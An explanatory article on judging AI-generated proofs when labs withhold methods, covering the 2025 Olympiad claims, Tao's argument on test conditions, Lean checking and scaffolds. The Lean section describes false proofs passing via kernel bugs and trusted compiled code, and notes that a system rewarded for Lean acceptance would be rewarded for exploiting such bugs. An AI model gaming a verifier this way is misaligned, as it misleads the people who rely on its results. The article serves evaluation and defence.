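# Judging AI-generated proofs when the method is undisclosed: what a lab must reveal before a result counts as a capability

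## What an announcement of an AI proof claims

AI-generated proofs are mathematical proofs written entirely or largely by systems built on large language models. AI companies have announced many of them since 2025, at first for competition problems and more recently for questions that had been open for decades. The companies usually publish the proof but often publish much less about how they got it, such as which system they ran, for how long, how many other problems it failed on, and what their staff did along the way. A mathematician, or in some cases a proof-checking program, can confirm that the proof is correct without this information, but working out what the system can do is harder.

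Most announcements make three claims without separating them. The result claim is that a stated theorem now has a proof. The capability claim is that a given system can solve a class of problems under stated conditions and at a stated cost. The credit claim is that the system deserves credit for the proof, rather than the people who ran it or whose work it drew on.

An announcement's result claim can be true while its capability and credit claims are false. Suppose a company announces that its system has proved a conjecture about graphs for $5,000 worth of computing, and the proof is correct. The announcement leaves out two facts that a reader could not learn from the proof. The company ran the system on 400 open conjectures at $5,000 each, and 399 of the runs failed. During the successful run, a staff mathematician read the failed drafts, remembered a lemma from an old doctoral thesis and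 typed it into the system's instructions. The result claim is true. Most readers would also conclude that the system can prove open conjectures of this kind for $5,000. That capability claim is false, because the company spent $2 million to get one success, which needed an expert's hint. The credit claim is false as well, because the decisive idea came from the thesis and from the mathematician who saw how to use it.

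Capability claims are especially hard to assess because they can leave so many details unspecified. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes the general claim as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Two people who fill in the template differently can look at the same proof, disagree about what AI can do, and both be right. Tao complains that the public evidence seldom lets anyone fill it in, because companies announce successes and not failures, and frequently leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing used and the overlap with earlier literature.

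An announcement can make clear what its numbers mean. Tao points to the second batch of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never posted online. The organizers gave ten such problems to four AI systems under controlled conditions, and experts refereed the answers. Seven problems received at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The seven is a combined total for the four systems, so it doesn't mean that any one of them solved all seven.

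### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained neural network that produces the text. A person or program gives it a *prompt*, text containing the problem and any instructions, examples or hints. The model then generates *output tokens* one at a time, each a word or part of a word. Before its answer, it may write a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning text that the company can publish or withhold. *Inference compute* is the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model. Companies that report it measure it in output tokens, hours or dollars.

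On hard problems, a model usually runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that prompts it, gives it tools, runs copies of it and combines their output. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) uses the other common name, harness, for everything in the system except the model. An *agent* is a running copy of a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the literature, trying a lemma and revising a draft. A *verifier* is a person, program or other model that checks candidate proofs during or after the search. *Lean* is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians trust it because a small, fixed core program does the checking.

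### The Olympiad of July 2025

In July 2025, people argued publicly about the difference between a correct proof and a demonstrated capability after AI results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for pre-university students. Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42, and that year 35 points earned a gold medal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores of 35, with full solutions to the first five problems and none to the sixth. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold medal before the end of 2025 at under 20 percent.

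OpenAI announced its result first, on July 19, soon after the closing ceremony. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei. Wei described an unreleased experimental model that had worked under the contestants' rules, from the official problem statements, with no tools and no internet. Three former Olympiad medalists graded each proof independently, then agreed unanimously on the scores. Wei's colleague Noam Brown added that the model was not specific to the Olympiad and that it "thinks for hours". OpenAI posted the proofs but did not reveal how the model differed from its predecessors, what each problem had cost or how it had prepared the training data. The critic Gary Marcus had asked about all three, The Decoder reported. Outsiders could not try the model either, because OpenAI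 did not plan to release anything that strong for several months.

DeepMind followed on July 21 and disclosed somewhat more. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, described a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. DeepMind had trained it further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, given it access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general tips on Olympiad problems to its instructions. The model finished within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart did not say how much compute it used or how many lines of reasoning it explored in parallel.

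The companies also differed in who did the grading. The Olympiad confirmed DeepMind's result, whereas OpenAI published its own before any official verification, as Davies (2025) reported for Euronews. Some of the people who had graded the students still objected to the word "official". *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Coordinators mark students' work more slowly, using confidential marking schemes and discussing the marks with one another to keep them consistent. Another grader, in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and wanted an arbiter outside the companies to set the test conditions and publish them.

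These objections do little to weaken the claims about results. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, publicly confirmed DeepMind's 35 points, and both companies had published their proofs. But Dolinar also wrote, in a statement that appears in The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025), that the Olympiad "cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute used". Nor could it validate whether any person had helped or whether the results were reproducible. DeepMind said at the end of its own announcement that the Olympiad had confirmed the answers but had not validated the system, the processes or the model.

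### Tao's argument about test conditions

Tao, a former Olympiad gold medalist, explained why this matters in a Mastodon post that same month. He argued that an AI system's capability varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help it gets and how its makers report the outcome. People tend to treat capability as a single quantity, he wrote, as if a task were simply within reach or not. He asked readers to imagine changing the rules of the Olympiad, to which each country normally sends six students and a team leader. The table lists most of his changes alongside their counterparts in an AI system and what the two companies had disclosed.

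| Change to the contest | Counterpart in an AI system | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days per problem, or a machine that speeds up time for the students | More inference compute | Contest hours; compute undisclosed | Contest hours; compute undisclosed |
| The leader rewrites the problems | People rephrase or translate the input | Official wording | Official wording |
| Textbooks, calculators, internet, proof assistants | Tools and reference material | No tools or internet | Curated collection of solutions |
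| The six students work together | Copies that share their progress | Undisclosed | Parallel reasoning; extent undisclosed |
| The leader gives hints | Hints in the prompt | Prompts undisclosed | General tips; text undisclosed |
| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Several attempts, one submission | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The students would still have written every solution, but Tao argued that a team that might not reliably reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. The changes are realistic. By Luong and Lockhart's own account, experts at the 2024 Olympiad translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean for DeepMind's earlier systems, which then worked on them for two to three days. The practice in the last row, producing n answers to one problem and submitting the one judged best, is called best-of-n.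 In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl remarked that human scores would probably improve too if students could work separately, meet, and hand in the strongest solution.

Tao described one more change, in which a team with no satisfactory solution withdraws and nobody learns that it took part. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that a student who scores zero on a problem still has the mark published. A company testing itself in private can withhold its bad scores and publish only the good ones.

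When MathArena, a project that runs models on competition problems, ran a parallel test on that summer's contest, the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no completely correct solution, Scientific American reported. Other researchers got the same model to solve the first five problems with more human assistance, including hints as slight as a suggestion to use induction. The scaffold can matter as much as the hints. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that one unchanged model scored 20.7 points on the 2026 problems in one scaffold and 32.0 in another.

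Tao concluded that nobody should make simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, without a controlled test whose method the competing teams had not chosen. He declined to comment on any self-reported competition result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest. A company that discloses its method afterwards can report whichever of its attempts did best.

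Some commentators thought this too severe. They argued that software can run many copies at once in ordinary use, so it is fair to do the same in a test. They also found the 2025 results impressive under any reading, because most high-school students would score close to zero even with nearly all of Tao's concessions. Both points are reasonable, and they answer the charge that the scores were hollow. But the numbers are still missing, and someone who wants to repeat the performance needs to know whether it takes ten copies or ten thousand.

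The choice of problems also affects what a medal shows. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, had warned before the contest that medals are a "fickle metric", because the cutoff depends on human scores and the problems that are hard for AI systems differ from those that are hard for humans. Its follow-up, *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), noted that the 2025 exam had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. A gold medal that year was therefore weaker evidence of ability on hard problems than usual.

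A year later, a team at the chip maker NVIDIA showed that a company can disclose nearly all of this. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's official entry in the 2026 Olympiad, which scored 30 points, one above that year's gold cutoff. The paper reports that the system began with 384 attempts at each problem, had models judge every attempt, and revised the best ones for up to eight rounds. The competition run used about 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 hours of processor time within the students' time limit, so that limit does not tightly bound compute. The team also disclosed that its own verifier had given the entry roughly 32 points, two more than the official graders gave.

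The 2025 scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Two Chinese companies reported perfect scores in 2026, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. AI has since been applied to research problems as famous as blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis, and the same problem of interpretation arises there. Liu records that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released in November 2026 as a Lean file, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note.

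### Who needs the judgment

A journal editor may need only the result claim. Mathematicians need the capability claim to decide whether to try a system on their own problems, and the credit claim settled to know whom to cite. Forecasters who mistake a one-in-400 success for a routine one will misjudge the pace of progress. Regulators whose rules depend on what a model can do need to know what resources and how much expert help it needs to do it. Buyers care about the version on sale, which in July 2025 was not the one either company had tested.

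Six questions take an announcement apart. Correctness comes first, since a failed proof leaves little else to judge.

1. Is the proof correct, and does it prove the theorem that the lab announced?
2. Which model produced it, in what scaffold and with what verifier?
3. How much compute did the lab spend, and how many attempts and failed problems lie behind the success?
4. What had the model trained on or looked up, and how close had earlier work come to the answer?
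5. What did people contribute, from choosing the problem to editing the final text?
6. What can an outsider still conclude when the lab leaves some of these questions unanswered?

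## Checking what has been proved

AI labs now often release a proof both as a paper in ordinary mathematical language and as a *formalization*, the theorem and its proof written in a language such as Lean. OpenAI released both on September 8, 2026, when it announced that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning that the speed of the fluid grows without bound in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify the Lean version. Readers have to judge the two versions separately, because the computer checks only the Lean file.

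### What Lean checks

An author working in Lean writes definitions, states a theorem in terms of them and gives a proof. The proof usually consists of *tactics*, short commands such as "simplify this expression" that leave the details to Lean. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof in its underlying logic, and its core program, the *kernel*, checks that proof one inference at a time. If a faulty tactic produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the file.

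When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions in the file and in the libraries it imports. A reader still has to check that no step is missing, that nobody has added an axiom, that the definitions are standard, and that the formal statement is the theorem the lab announced.

Missing steps in a Lean proof are easy to find. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof, so a theorem can look finished in the editor while it depends on an unproved lemma elsewhere. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. A complete proof needs at most three axioms, all standard in Lean's logic, and any "sorry" appears in the list as an extra one. In 2025 a Lean user noticed that some proofs published with the AI model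 DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid. A bug in an old version of Lean had let a failed search command insert "sorry" without warning. One participant in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, an online discussion opened by Rute (2025), pointed out that the axiom list would have exposed the problem.

The same list exposes axioms that an author has added. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a tiny "proof" that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's editor marked it as correct. When a program asked for a piece of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logic gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The proof used both answers to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows. This required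 trusting the result of compiled code, and that trust appeared in the axiom list as a fourth entry.

Someone who understands the mathematics has to check the statement and the definitions. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to some other statement and prove that. An author can also redefine the natural numbers so that a theorem only looks like Fermat's. For several famous problems, Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, contains statements that its maintainers have checked. For other theorems, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one.

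A small difference in a theorem's statement can determine whether its proof solves the intended problem. The official Navier–Stokes problem offers four alternatives. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the Lean files, the company proved the two called C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had earlier produced blowup with forces that were not smooth enough for the prize problem, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* recounts. A Lean theorem about such a force could compile without errors but would not solve the prize problem.

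### The comparator and its challenge file

A statement is hard to check when it sits among millions of lines of machine-written code, any of which might change what a definition means. A tool called the *comparator* lets the reader ignore most of that code. Someone the reader trusts writes a short *challenge file* containing the definitions and the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof. The lab supplies a *solution file* containing the same theorem with a proof.

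The tool builds both files in an isolated environment so that hostile code cannot tamper with the check. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool then confirms that the theorem and all the definitions used to state it are identical in both files. It also checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* shows how little a reader still has to check. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had written a Lean library that refutes a form of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. The challenge file defines the number of such pairs and states the theorem, using only Mathlib. A reader who agrees that this file states the theorem correctly does not need to read or trust any of the proof code.

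The comparator is less reliable when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the solver fill in a blank and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to what they wrote. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could write the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. Somebody therefore has to read what the solver wrote.

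The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The file contained no "sorry", but it exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the comparator would not have caught this bug by itself. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. Lean's guidance classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. A system that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its output would also be rewarded for exploiting such bugs.

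The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through all these checks. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it on November 20, 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in a joint statement. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) gives the full text. Dozens of people had compiled the library, and two independent tools, one of them the comparator, had confirmed that its theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers had accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland also ran nanoda on the proof in about 28 minutes and another checker in about three.

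### When the paper and the Lean file differ

Alpöge published a Lean library with a four-page note, so there was no long paper to compare it with. OpenAI published a 166-page paper on Navier–Stokes along with its Lean files. In October 2026 three mathematicians showed why the files do not establish that the paper is correct, although many readers had taken them as evidence that it was.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two kinds of *autoformalization*, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by an AI system. In the first, the system gets a correctly translated theorem statement and a written proof, and it succeeds if Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. In the second, it has to translate the whole text, including every definition, lemma and argument, without changing the meaning. Only the second could show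 that the written proof is correct.

Their simplest example is the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1, but this factorization gives −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. Lean accepted the new proof even though the original written proof was still wrong.

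A model can also replace a correct written proof with a different one. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a proof that the square of a real symmetric matrix has a non-negative trace (the sum of its diagonal entries). Their proof first changed coordinates to make the matrix diagonal. The model skipped that step and wrote the trace directly as a sum of squares.

Both results are to be expected from how these systems work. The system drafts a Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the Lean proof still follows the written proof's reasoning. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

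Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns the reversal of a derivative. Given a function F on a two-dimensional torus (a square with opposite edges joined) whose average is zero, the proof needs the function whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of that function and its first m derivatives:

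‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Here N is the derivative in the fixed direction and N⁻¹ is its inverse. The norm ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r, and Cₘ is a constant that does not depend on F. The paper's estimate therefore requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean estimates require m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a different argument. Both versions break F into waves of frequency k and add up their contributions. Each derivative of F that the proof controls makes the high-frequency contributions smaller by a factor of about |k|. Reversing the derivative removes one such factor, and taking m derivatives of the result removes m more. The paper starts with m + 4 derivatives, so the final contributions are about 1/|k|³, which have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that produces 1/|k|⁴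 instead, so it needs one more derivative.

The Lean estimate is weaker than the paper's because it assumes more about F. It is enough for the theorem, since Lean accepted the complete proof, but Lean has not checked the paper's sharper bound.

A second, larger mismatch concerns Equation 10.19, which bounds a term involving pressure as a step towards showing that two solutions must be identical. The Lean proof uses different inequalities to reach a different bound, which also depends on how steeply the difference between the two solutions varies. The paper's bound does not include that quantity and does not follow from the Lean bound. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in about three minutes when asked, but Bastounis and colleagues call the manual checking delicate and highly time-consuming, and they expect that there are more mismatches.

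None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes it, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). That is plausible, and it fits the company's description of its Lean files as formalizations of the paper's "results". But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one that isn't in the paper.

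In the discussion that Rute opened, Timothy Chow observed that matching an arbitrary lemma in a preprint to its Lean version is much harder than confirming the statement of a famous conjecture. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released his proof, but for Lemma 8.6, Bastounis and colleagues had to compare the paper with the Lean code themselves. A mathematician who wants to reuse that lemma should check the written argument or find out exactly what the Lean file proves.

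### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is an imaginary textbook with a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For polynomial number e, its author defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and notes that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

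The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists. For the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 it does not, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. A faithful translator would have refused to translate the remark, but Lean can accept a translation because its standard operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The file compiles with nₑ = 0 and rₑ = 1, so it contains a theorem about the number 1, although the textbook's number does not exist.

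The theorem concerns whether a translator can always determine when to refuse. For k of at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every e whether nₑ exists, even if it can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a given program will halt on a given input. The proof uses the fact that for any program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. Deciding whether nₑ exists then amounts to deciding whether the program runs forever on at least one input. The oracle can settle any single input, but there are infinitely many inputs to check.

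The problem keeps getting harder, without limit, as the definitions get more complicated. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem", by which they mean any problem at a finite level of a standard scale of difficulty.

The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it applies to a translator that must handle every possible text, always giving either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know". One could also question the standard of faithfulness, since a human translator might add "if such an n exists" to the Lean statement. The theorem does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which involve ordinary estimates and arose because the test for success ignored the written argument.

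Experience with current systems is a better guide to their reliability. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, using other AI models to check most of the translations for faithfulness. For one book, it reported that 56 percent of the target statements had been formalized. Bastounis and colleagues report that the Lean user Jack McCarthy went through them and could not find one without a fatal error.

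### Formal checking and expert review

Lean checking and expert review are both called verification, but they overlap less than the shared name implies. Lean finds any gap in the reasoning of a formal proof, however long. Expert reviewers read the paper, so they can notice that a lemma is wrong, that the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, or that the main idea came from someone else.

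Formal checking is now much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Andrew Wiles's 129-page 1995 proof took months to verify. In 2026, Anthropic's agents wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, compiled the 13 million lines himself and ran the standard checking tool. He also had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the hundred or so it found, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

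Review by mathematicians still takes months or years. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22, a day after the joint statement. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. That delay is a poor reason to doubt a proof that several independent programs have checked, but it gives people time to work out what is new in the proof.

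Lean cannot measure novelty or importance. Buzzard said that the Fermat formalization follows the early literature and adds nothing to the mathematics, although it is a striking demonstration of what AI can formalize. Judging the Navier–Stokes proof required people who knew the field. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy the AI-assisted teams had built on. Experts found OpenAI's paper very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI in his own work, accepted that the proof was correct because the Lean code compiled, but said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much."

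Labs could make both kinds of checking easier. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from the advisory group AGMAI, asks labs to supply a challenge file with each formalization. It also suggests that they provide data linking each part of the paper to its Lean counterpart, which would help readers find mismatches like the one in Lemma 8.6.

Even complete verification supports only the claim that the result is correct. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files would compile the same way regardless of what the search cost, how many attempts failed or how much people helped. As menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out, the verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that the public version of Claude could find it alone, and Alpöge's account of the collaboration does not give outsiders a procedure they could repeat.

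## Identifying the system: model, scaffold and verifier

An AI proof sometimes comes from typing the problem into a model and getting a proof back, but more often the model runs inside a scaffold that calls it many times, feeds criticism back to it and discards most of what it writes. Reports usually name a model, which suggests the simpler process. Somebody who knows only the model's name cannot repeat the result or tell how much the scaffold contributed.

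### Four common arrangements

The simplest arrangement is one model answering one prompt. A correct proof obtained this way is the most direct evidence of what the bare model can do. Models now do very well on competition problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5 percent on that year's problems.

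Even a simple test has settings that change the result. MathArena's staff found that the phrase "think step by step" made one Google model stop reasoning too early. Some services ran OpenAI's open models at medium reasoning effort regardless of what the user requested. On a set of problems that require programming, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25 to 50 percent when MathArena raised its limit on tool calls from 20 to 200. A low score can therefore be due more to the test's settings than to the model.

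Another common scaffold is a loop in which one copy of the model writes a proof, another criticizes it and the first revises it. Huang and Yang (2025) published such a loop, with its prompts and code, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. The model first writes a solution, under instructions to be rigorous and to state when a proof is incomplete, and then improves its own draft. The same model, given a different prompt, then acts as the verifier and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. An optional step deletes mistaken complaints from the list. The model then revises the solution and the verifier checks it again. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious problems persist.

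Part of the benefit is extra room to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro could generate at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Each further step gave it up to 32,768 more. If the model has no tools or hints, a successful proof shows that the bare model can produce every idea in it, though a person who asks only once may never see those ideas. Huang and Yang sampled the model's first drafts and found their quality "pretty low".

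A model can search for a formal proof by writing an attempt in Lean, reading the errors Lean reports and trying again. Without such a setup, the same model may be almost unable to do the task. On *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics in Lean, two models solved 163 and 148 of 230 problems with the full agent setup, but only 6 and 3 without it. Success in such a search shows that a model can make good use of Lean's error messages, but it is weak evidence that the model could write the same proof unaided.

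The largest scaffolds run many agents that exchange messages. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents. One agent might split the problem into lemmas while others try to prove them or look for counterexamples. When an agent proves a lemma, the scaffold can pass it to the rest. All the agents may be copies of one model, but the outcome also depends on how the software divides the work, which results it shares and when it abandons an approach. Of the four arrangements, this one provides the least evidence of what a single copy could do.

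*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a smaller system, in which separate sessions solve, review and verify, and share a wiki of mathematics. Its developers tested it on 50 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems that require Lean proofs. Called directly, the model Kimi K3 solved 1 problem and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3. In the full system, Kimi K3 solved 47 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50. The developers call these results provisional. The gap between the models was 2 problems when they were called directly, 42 in a version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and 3 in the full system, so comparing them in only one setting would not reliably show how they compare in the others.

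### The 2025 Olympiad problems with and without a loop

Two groups tested the same public models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which allows a rough comparison. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, had each model write 32 proofs per problem and then pick one itself through a knockout tournament. They repeated this four times. Two human judges independently graded each chosen proof without knowing which model had written it. Huang and Yang ran three of the models through their loop with all tools off.

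| Model | Balunovic and colleagues, best of 32 | Huang and Yang, loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 of 42 points (38%) | 5 of 6 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 of 42 points (32%) | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 of 42 points (12%) | 5 of 6 problems |

In the first test, no model reached the 19 points needed for a bronze medal. Five complete solutions would have earned gold. The test already included a simple scaffold, in which each model chose among 32 drafts. One judge looked at some of the unselected drafts and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10 percent without this selection.

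The two tests differed in more than the loop, so the difference in scores does not isolate the loop's contribution, although Huang and Yang argue that it does. Balunovic and colleagues averaged four graded runs, while Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution and did not say how many. Huang and Yang published the proofs but reported no outside grading. Their paper also gives the result as 85.7 percent, although five of six is 83.3, and cites a baseline of 21.4 percent for Grok 4, well above the 12 percent in the table. Grok 4 had often given MathArena little more than a final answer, so part of its gain may have come simply from writing out an argument.

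Hints are a smaller problem. In the first version of the experiment, Huang and Yang told Gemini 2.5 Pro to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. With more compute, the model later solved both without hints. GPT-5 and Grok 4 produced all their solutions without hints. The hints evidently reduced the compute needed, but Huang and Yang did not report by how much.

A cleaner test followed at the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro and had its own experts grade the proofs. The loop scored 94.5 percent, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. Huang and Yang report 57.7 percent and 92nd place for the model alone, though *Beyond Benchmarks* describes the Gemini baseline as another best-of-32 selection. The test had only ten problems, but the gap was large,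 and MathArena ran and graded both versions.

These results show that in 2025 a few pages of prompts could raise a public model's score from below bronze to a probable gold. Newer models do much of this reasoning without an external loop, so the same scaffold may not add as much today.

### Research problems in 2026

MathArena tried a variant of the same loop on research mathematics in 2026. Its benchmark BrokenArXiv consists of theorems from the abstracts of recent papers, each altered to be false but still plausible. The model is told to prove the false statement, and it succeeds if it points out the problem or admits that it has no proof. On 56 such statements, MathArena compared a single attempt with a loop that allowed up to two rounds of criticism and revision.

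| Model | Single attempt | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 27.8% |

The loop helped two models a great deal and the third hardly at all. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models usually failed by continuing to repair a flawed proof when they should have rejected the statement. The experiment measures resistance to false claims, not the ability to prove true ones, so it cannot show how much a loop helps on an open conjecture. It does show that a gain measured with one model may not carry over to another.

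The fit between model and scaffold matters in other tests too. A scaffold designed for DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 86 percent on the 2025 Putnam competition with another DeepSeek model, enough to rank among the top three human contestants. When MathArena ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the same scaffold on hard competition problems and research questions, the scaffold did worse than three alternatives. *AIProver* (2026) suggests that one reason is that a model trained inside a scaffold has some of the scaffold's contribution in its weights. Mistral had trained its Lean model, Leanstral, inside a scaffold much like the AIProver team's initial one. The team then used Leanstral to search for a better scaffold, and Leanstral's score on the loosest of three criteria rose from 57.6 to 84.4 percent. A second model, without that training, went from 30.6 to 60.4 percent in the same two scaffolds.

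Changing the scaffold does not always change the score much. *AutoformBench* ran Claude Opus 5 on 341 tasks in both a plain agent loop and Anthropic's Claude Code. The model solved 211 tasks in one and 218 in the other, and the outcome was the same on 308 tasks. Comparisons between companies' published scores are harder to interpret, because they may use different model versions, reasoning settings and numbers of retries. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, treats the scores that vendors report for coding agents as upper limits and warns against reading them as controlled experiments.

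### Verifiers inside the search

A verifier that runs during the search affects what the system finds, because the model revises its work in response, whereas one that runs after the search can only accept or reject the result. OpenAI's Lean check of the Navier–Stokes proof came after the search, so it did not help the agents find the proof.

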